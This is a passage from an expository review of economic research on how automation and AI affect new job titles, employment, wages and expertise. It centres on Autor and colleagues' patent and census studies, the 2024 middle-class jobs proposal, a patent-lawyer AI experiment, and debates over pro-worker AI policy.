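Growing demand for an occupation could both attract inventors and lead to new job titles, without the inventions causing the titles. To test for this, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents, which differ from patents of the previous five years but resemble those of the following ten. A breakthrough tends to set off further inventions. Fields with 10 percent more breakthroughs had about 4 percent more patents two decades later, after accounting for how many ordinary patents they had at the start. These fields did not have more patents in the decade before the breakthroughs, so the breakthroughs were not simply happening where there was already more patenting.

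The researchers then used only the part of each occupation's exposure that breakthroughs from two decades earlier could predict, because a surge in demand for nail technicians in 1995, for example, cannot have caused a breakthrough in 1975. They found that 10 percent more augmentation exposure produced between 2 and 3 percent more new titles in a decade, depending on the controls, while automation had no consistent effect. This is fairly strong evidence of causation, though it is weaker for the years before 1980, when breakthroughs predict later patents less well. The method also depends on the assumption that old breakthroughs affect new job titles only through the inventions that followed them.

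Changes in what people buy also affect where new kinds of jobs appear. After 1990, occupations exposed to Chinese import competition gained fewer new titles than similar occupations, although they had not lagged in the previous two decades. As the age structure of the population changed, occupations that served growing age groups gained more new titles. Ten percent more exposure to this demand led to between 1.3 and 1.9 percent more new titles. This helps to explain the new specialties among waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, whose work few patents augment.

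### Effects on employment and pay

An occupation can gain new titles and still lose workers, so the researchers also measured employment and the wage bill, or total pay, comparing occupations within the same industry. Using the breakthrough method, they found that 10 percent more augmentation exposure raised employment by 0.36 percent over a decade, and 10 percent more automation exposure reduced it by 0.42 percent. The same increase in augmentation exposure raised the wage bill by 0.44 percent after adjustment for changes in who did the work, so pay per worker also rose slightly.

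The balance between job gains from augmentation and job losses from automation seems to have worsened since 1980. The employment gain from 10 percent more augmentation fell from 0.52 percent in the earlier period to 0.28 percent in the later one, while the loss from 10 percent more automation grew from 0.28 to 0.51 percent. The earlier automation estimate is so imprecise that the true loss could be zero or as large as the later one. Simpler comparisons that do not use breakthroughs are more precise, and they show the loss growing from 0.15 to 0.39 percent. The effect of augmentation on new titles also fell by about half. Acemoglu and Restrepo had reached a similar conclusion using a different method, which makes the finding more credible. But Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

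These estimates cannot show whether new work replaced all the jobs that automation removed. They compare occupations, so they miss anything that raises or lowers employment across all occupations, including much of the extra spending that Autor emphasized in 2015. Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, who compared local areas instead of occupations, found that service employment grew faster in places with more exposure to automation patents.

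### Counting the workers directly

The same four economists later gained access to individual workers' descriptions of their jobs. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses the full 1940 and 1950 censuses and confidential survey records of about 18 million workers from 2011 to 2023. Software matched each description to the closest title in the census index.

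They found that 18.3 percent of recent workers were in jobs introduced since 1970. Part of the difference from the earlier 60 percent is the starting date, since titles added between 1940 and 1970 no longer count as new. But the older method gives 32.8 percent even for titles added since 1970, so counting people directly cuts the estimate by almost half. The gap varies greatly between occupations:

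| Occupation group | New titles as a share of all titles (%) | Share of workers in new titles (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sales | 44.9 | 7.3 |
| Clerical and administrative | 31.9 | 15.4 |
| Professionals | 33.0 | 18.3 |
| Technicians | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Health services | 43.0 | 53.7 |
| All occupations | 32.8 | 18.3 |

The older method assumes that new titles have as many workers as existing ones in the same occupation. This can overstate new work, because new titles take time to attract workers and some never attract many. But when Lin tested the assumption on a 1971 survey that recorded exact titles, he found that new titles had more workers than existing ones in the same occupation, so the method would have understated new work. The direct count may also be somewhat too low, because the researchers classified doubtful matches as existing work and the index has no titles from after 2018.

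If the 60 percent figure is too high in the same proportion, the true share is about one-third. The error is probably smaller, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had more time to gain workers. But changes in occupation codes prevented the researchers from extending the direct count back to 1940, so the claim that most current work is new since 1940 is much less secure than the patent results. Those results use the number of titles and the total employment in each occupation, and do not depend on how many people hold each title.

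More educated workers are more likely to do new work. People with advanced degrees are 2.9 percentage points more likely to do it than high school graduates in the same occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 are slightly more likely to do it than older workers in the same kind of job, but across all occupations, workers aged 30 to 54 are more likely to do it than those under 30. Among people with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs made up more than 40 percent of new work in the 1940s but make up less than 25 percent now, and health and personal services together account for more.

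People in new work earn about 17 percent more than other workers, mostly because much new work is in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium is only 1.8 percent. This adjusted premium is nearly 4 percent for new work linked to technology and 1 percent for the rest.

The premium is largest for the newest job titles. Workers in titles introduced between 2000 and 2018 earn almost 5 percent more than comparable workers in titles that already existed in 1970. The premium is 1.6 percent for titles from 1980 to 2000, and titles from the 1970s pay slightly less than the older jobs. Among technology-linked titles, it falls from more than 9 percent for the newest to almost nothing for the oldest. Autor and colleagues attribute this pattern to scarcity, because few people have the expertise at first and the premium shrinks as others learn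 it. But all these wages come from the same years, so the older titles may never have paid a large premium. The premium is smaller for older titles in both technology-linked and other new work, which makes scarcity the more likely explanation, though falling demand for aging skills could have the same effect.

It is less clear whether individual workers keep the benefit. The researchers followed 1.8 million workers from 1940 to 1950. Among them, 19 percent of those who did new work in 1940 also did new work in 1950, compared with 7 percent of the others. Having done new work in 1940 was associated with about 1 percent higher pay in 1950, but the difference falls to 0.7 percent and is only marginally significant after accounting for workers' 1940 pay.

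The follow-up also shows that government spending can lead to new work. During the Second World War, the US government financed large factories in some counties. By 1950, the share of workers doing new work was 0.35 percentage points higher there than in comparable counties, although there had been no difference in 1940. The effect was modest, given that about 7 percent of all workers were doing new work, but it extended to people who had lived in those counties before the war.

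### When machines take the new tasks

A new task does not necessarily become a job for people. Filtering spam out of email was not a task in 1940, and software has done nearly all of it since the need arose. Susskind raised this possibility. The economist Wassily Leontief made a similar point in 1983 when he compared human workers to farm horses, whose role shrank and then disappeared when tractors arrived.

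The research on new work cannot rule this out. The census asks people about their jobs, so a task that machines do from the start never gets a job title. Autor and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that automation innovations may well create new tasks for machines, and that they had no way to measure them. Their data include only the new tasks that people came to do, so they cannot show what share of all new tasks went to people or whether that share is falling. Acemoglu and Restrepo's conclusion that new tasks always raise the demand for labor does not resolve the objection, because they define new tasks as ones in which people have the advantage.

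People used to have an advantage in many new tasks because nobody had yet worked out the rules a program would need. Machine learning reduces that advantage because it relies on examples instead of written rules, although a new specialty may have few examples at first. The patent and job-title data in both studies end in 2018, before generative AI came into wide use, so they cannot show how much of the advantage remains.

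## The 2024 proposal: using AI to rebuild middle-class jobs

In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), an essay for *Noema* magazine, Autor asked whether AI could bring back some of the middle-wage jobs that computers had helped to eliminate. The essay is about expertise, the knowledge or skill that a valued task requires. Expertise earns a high wage only when it is scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could fill in for a crossing guard at short notice, while a crossing guard would need years of training to work as a controller.

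### From the workshop to the office computer

Before factories, artisans spent years learning the steps of their trade and the judgment to vary them. A blacksmith who made two muskets to the same design filed every part to fit its own gun, so no part of one would fit the other. Factories divided such work into simple steps that untrained people, often children, could do for very low pay. By Autor's account, working-class living standards took five decades to start rising.

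Later, employers needed people to operate and repair more complicated machines, and to work in offices as typists, bookkeepers and telephone operators. Autor calls these workers' knowledge "mass expertise." It often required reading and arithmetic, which more and more Americans had learned in high school, and it helped to build a new middle class. But managers did not want these workers to improvise, and most of their expertise consisted of following rules, which is what computers later did best.

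Autor argues that computers strengthened hierarchies, although many people had expected them to do the opposite by making information easier to get. In his view, information is mainly useful to people who are qualified to make decisions with it, so computers made highly trained professionals more valuable. Services that depend on these professionals also grew expensive. Autor cites an estimate by economists Emily Dohrman and Bruce Fallick that over four decades, prices rose by about 200 percent in health care and 600 percent in education, relative to household incomes.

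AI might reverse this process because it learns from examples and can therefore help with tasks that require judgment as well as those that follow rules. Autor suggests that, with guidance from AI, more workers with the right basic training could make some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors now make. People without college degrees would have better jobs, earnings would be more equal, and the services these professionals provide would cost less.

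Autor's example of such a transfer is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who may diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, which once only doctors could do. The number of nurse practitioners in the United States rose from about 81,000 in 2011 to 224,000 in 2022, when their median salary was $125,900. Electronic medical records helped them make better decisions, but Autor gives most of the credit to institutions. In the early 1960s, a group of nurses and doctors created the occupation in response to a growing shortage of primary care physicians. Establishing it took training programs, a certification system and a long fight with the American Medical Association over the right to practice.

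Nurse practitioners show that people with less training than a doctor can take over some of a doctor's decisions on a large scale. But they are a poor model for workers without degrees, and their numbers grew without much help from AI.

Autor describes the thesis as "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable". He argues that what AI does to jobs will depend on the choices of governments, companies and workers, just as North Korea has nuclear weapons and no civilian nuclear power plants, while Japan has dozens of plants and no weapons. He concedes that nothing guarantees as much new work as automation removes. He does make one firm prediction, that rich countries will run short of workers before they run short of jobs, because birth rates have fallen. Lower birth rates don't resolve Susskind and Korinek's doubts about how many workers employers will want.

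### Removing the easy tasks or the hard ones

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that when a machine takes over part of a job, the pay of the people who still do it can rise or fall, depending on which part the machine takes. In their model, each worker must be able to do all the tasks that remain. If the machine takes the simple tasks, workers spend their time on the difficult ones, fewer people qualify for the job, and its wage rises. If the machine takes the difficult tasks, more people can do what is left, so the job gains workers and its wage falls.

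Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did much routine work that computers later took over. Accounting clerks lost mostly basic bookkeeping and kept the problems that need specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices and checking goods against specifications, and kept the counting, weighing and stocking.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly wage, 1980 | Real hourly wage, 2018 |
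|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Inventory clerks earned slightly more than accounting clerks in 1980 and about a third less in 2018. One pair of occupations proves little, since the growth of online shopping would also have added inventory clerks, so Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations. They matched task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018 to see which tasks each occupation had lost or gained, and rated the expertise of each task by the words in its description. They treated a word as a sign of expertise if it is rare in ordinary writing and belongs to a predictable field, such as plumbing or ornithology.

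Wages rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, where the remaining and added tasks required more expertise than before, and the reverse happened where they required less. This helps explain why an occupation's employment and pay often failed to move together, as critics of Autor's polarization research had pointed out. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk became so productive that employers needed fewer of them. Their model excludes this possibility by assuming that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is greater than one.

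The model also implies that the 2024 proposal would lower pay for the expert tasks it opens to more workers. If an AI tool lets nurses do a doctor's task, the task requires less expertise, so more people can do it and it pays less than when only doctors could. A nurse still gains if the new task pays better than the old ones. But the pay premium for expert work shrinks as AI helps more people do it.

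### Early experiments with AI assistance

Autor cited three studies from 2023 as evidence that AI could support less skilled workers. In an experiment by Sida Peng and co-authors, programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a task about 56 percent faster than those without it. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave ChatGPT to half of a group of marketers, consultants, managers and other professionals doing writing tasks. It cut their time by 40 percent, and the weakest writers improved most, doing about as well as the median writer without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied customer service agents who received suggested replies from AI. The agents' productivity rose by about 14 percent on average and by more among novices, who reached the level of experienced agents in three months instead of ten.

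Autor called these studies a proof of concept. In the writing and customer service studies, AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers, but only among people doing the same work. None of the three studies tested whether workers in a lower-paid occupation could take over the tasks of a higher-paid one, which the proposal requires. The results also measure what people produced with the tool, so they don't show how much anyone learned.

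In a fourth experiment, by contrast, AI did not improve radiologists' diagnoses. Nikhil Agarwal and co-authors gave the radiologists AI predictions that were at least as accurate as those of almost two-thirds of the participants, but the radiologists often overruled the AI when it was confident and deferred to it when it was uncertain. Autor concluded that doctors need training in how to use AI, though a hospital might instead conclude that the AI should read some images alone.

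### The patent-lawyer experiment

Autor later tested whether people learn from working with AI. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US law firms for three months. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI drafting assistant, and the other 43 worked without one.

Park (2026) describes the tests in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the paper. The lawyers drafted part of a patent application from a fictional inventor's notes and drawings after about 10 days and again after about 90. At the end, all of them also corrected a draft full of errors without AI. Attorneys from a separate firm graded the work without knowing who had used the assistant.

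Access to AI raised lawyers' drafting scores by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. The 10-day gain equals a rise of about 10 percentile points among lawyers without AI. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained more than senior lawyers.

In the unaided task, seniors who had been using AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not. Juniors showed no average gain. Their scores spread out, with more strong and more weak results, according to *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary by Autor and Tanya Rodchenko. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI looked like "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

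That conclusion is too strong for the data on juniors. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, and seven of those had worked without AI. Between groups that small, chance would typically produce a gap of around 0.45 standard deviations, as large as the gain among seniors. The juniors may have learned as much as the seniors without the experiment detecting it. Correcting a draft is also closer to a senior lawyer's usual work, so the test may not have measured what juniors learned about writing one.

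Lichtenberg reports that the paper lists all six of Autor's co-authors as Google employees, and that Google conducted the study and paid its direct costs. The assistant was an unreleased Google product, and the firms regularly draft patents for Google. MIT's human-subjects committee determined that MIT was not engaged in the research. Google described the paper as independent research that Autor did as a visiting fellow at the company. Blind grading limits the room for bias, and so does the study's entry in a public registry, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, which sets out the tasks with and without AI.

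Other studies do not support a simple rule that only experts learn from AI. In an experiment by Reyes, AI hardly changed the quality of students' essays while they could use it. A week later, when they wrote unaided, the students who had used it did better on style and relevance. The improvement was larger among those who had asked AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text wrote better essays at the time but lost the advantage without it. If students chose how to use AI, some of this difference may reflect the kind of student who asks for explanations.

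Experienced workers can also get worse at their jobs after they start using AI. Scientific American describes a study of Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had an AI system that flags possible precancerous growths, they found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of examinations. After they began using it, that rate fell significantly on days when the system was unavailable. The study is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

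One explanation for all these results is that people learn when they still have to do the thinking. A student who asks for an explanation still has to write the essay, and a senior lawyer knows enough to question a suggested claim, but a doctor whose screen marks the growths can stop looking so hard. If this explanation is right, AI could train people for more expert work, but only if employers and schools make them practice judgment instead of just accepting its output.

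### Whether AI needs the middle-skill worker

One objection to Autor's proposal is that it requires AI good enough to guide a nurse but not good enough to replace one. In 2024 he answered by comparing AI to repair videos on YouTube. An amateur who follows a video to replace an old fuse box may find halfway through that the wiring looks different, and risks a shock or a fire. An electrician can use the same video safely. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) add in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that a machine working alone must be almost flawless, whereas a tool that assists an expert can be useful even if it sometimes fails.

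This reply gets weaker as AI makes fewer mistakes. In 2024, Autor cited the difficulties of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt that robots would soon do skilled physical work in unpredictable places. Two years later, he and his co-authors wrote that fully autonomous taxis were spreading across American cities. AI may be getting better at drafting patents too. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*, current and former lawyers for Google and Meta say that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents in blind tests. Both companies develop AI, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

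The proposal is more convincing for work such as inserting a catheter or rewiring a house, where someone must still use their hands and deal with surprises. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that AI has more potential to help workers in jobs that don't require a degree than in conventional white-collar work.

### Experts' pay and licensing

If more people can do expert work, existing experts may earn less. Acemoglu and colleagues accept this, and they do not count "expertise-leveling" tools, which let less expert workers do such work, as clearly good for workers. One of their examples is a nurse practitioner who uses better tools to do a doctor's tasks. Autor had hoped for this kind of change in 2024, so this is a notable change of emphasis.

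They also discuss ride-hailing apps, which let people drive passengers without knowing the streets or having a taxi medallion. The number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs grew between 2000 and 2018, but their average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the average for all workers. Some experts can avoid such losses by moving to harder cases, as doctors might if nurses handled the simpler ones. Customers gain from lower prices. The argument for spreading expertise is that newcomers and customers gain more than existing experts lose, but Autor does not estimate either amount in his essay.

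Experts can also use licensing rules to keep newcomers out. The American Medical Association has resisted a wider role for nurse practitioners for decades. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that licensing generally raises prices and has, at best, mixed effects on quality. They want policymakers to loosen the rules.

But whoever takes over a decision must also answer for mistakes. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, notes that US patent office guidance still requires practitioners who use AI to check that their submissions are accurate. Junior lawyers in the experiment wrote better drafts with AI but, on average, did no better at correcting a bad one. A regulator would want evidence about their ability to correct drafts before loosening the rules.

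### Why firms may prefer automation

Employers may use AI to replace workers' expertise even where AI could extend it. Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technology as technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The clearest case is technology that creates new tasks. Fiber-optic cable, for example, gave electricians new systems to learn, while a robot that installed cable would make some of their knowledge worthless. A faster wire stripper could help or hurt electricians, because they would get more done but the price of their work might fall.

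One of their examples is already in use in China, where food delivery workers often have to phone customers to get into a building. In 2024 a delivery platform gave workers with hearing impairments a chatbot that converts speech to text and text to speech. These workers had been getting worse reviews than others, and the tool closed the gap. It took over talking on the phone, which needs little expertise but had kept them from making full use of their experience.

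Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why firms may build too few pro-worker tools. Employees whose knowledge is essential to a profitable product can bargain for higher pay. Managers may automate these employees' work to weaken their bargaining power, even if the firm produces less, as long as shareholders get a large enough share of what remains. AI developers have built their businesses around selling automation to companies, and many researchers treat artificial general intelligence as the field's highest goal. But Acemoglu and colleagues admit that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or not yet feasible, and their evidence that firms neglect them is largely anecdotal.

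Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policies. The most concrete are for health care and education, where the government already pays much of the bill. Public insurance covered 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023. Agencies could buy tools that support nurses and teachers, and public insurers could pay for care by non-physicians who use AI. Governments would need to hire AI specialists to do this well. The proposals also include research grants and prize competitions, and a tax code that no longer favors equipment and software over hiring. The rest are stronger antitrust enforcement, a greater say for workers, legal protection for people whose work firms use to train AI, and looser licensing. The last two conflict to some extent, because legal protection would help experts keep their knowledge scarce, while looser licensing would expose them to more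 competition.

The economist Joshua Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, objects that the paper does not make clear what pro-worker AI is. One of its examples supports this criticism. An app called Empowerment Companion guides custodial workers through cleaning tasks and uses computer vision to check the results, while Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two apps use much the same technology and say that they differ in intention. They cannot predict whether employers will find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. A tax rule cannot easily distinguish between the two apps. Public purchasing has a better chance, because a school or public hospital can decide how its staff will use the tools it buys.
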